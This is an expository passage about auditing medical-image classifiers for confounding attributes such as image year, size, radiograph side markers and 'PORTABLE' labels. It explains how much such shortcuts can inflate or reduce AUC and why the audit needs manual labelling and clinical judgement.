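Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a seemingly small utility of 0.05 could lower a classifier's performance. They planted an artificial attribute that a network could always detect, varied how strongly it was associated with the diagnosis, and trained a classifier at each level. They then tested the classifiers on images in which the association was reversed. When the planted attribute had the same utility as the year or the image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. They treat this as an approximate upper limit, because natural attributes are harder to detect than the planted one.

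In a collection where half the patients are sick, a binary attribute with a utility of 0.05 bits agrees with the diagnosis in about 63% of images, which gives it an AUC of 0.63. Yi and colleagues' network achieved a similar AUC, 0.638, with side markers alone, so a marker could be about as informative as the year was for the skin lesions. The loss of 0.2 might not be the same for arm radiographs, because it depends on how easily a network can learn to recognize the disease itself.

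The audit by Drenkow and colleagues can find watermarks on X-ray images only if someone has recorded which images have them, although the researchers say it would find them automatically. File headers often omit even the projection and are unlikely to describe the style of a letter or the width of a dark frame. A developer would first have to label these features, perhaps with software that finds text and markers. Discarding images with missing information, as the researchers did for the skin lesions, could also hide a cue. In their intensive-care data, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, much as markers were more often missing from mobile radiographs in Adelaide.

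Someone with medical knowledge also has to judge the results, because the audit does not separate signs of disease from confounding signals. An enlarged heart would have high utility and high detectability for heart failure, and a classifier should use it. The word PORTABLE gets the same kind of score, although it is not a sign of disease.

Developers can run the same audit on their test images to find out which attributes could inflate the AUC there.
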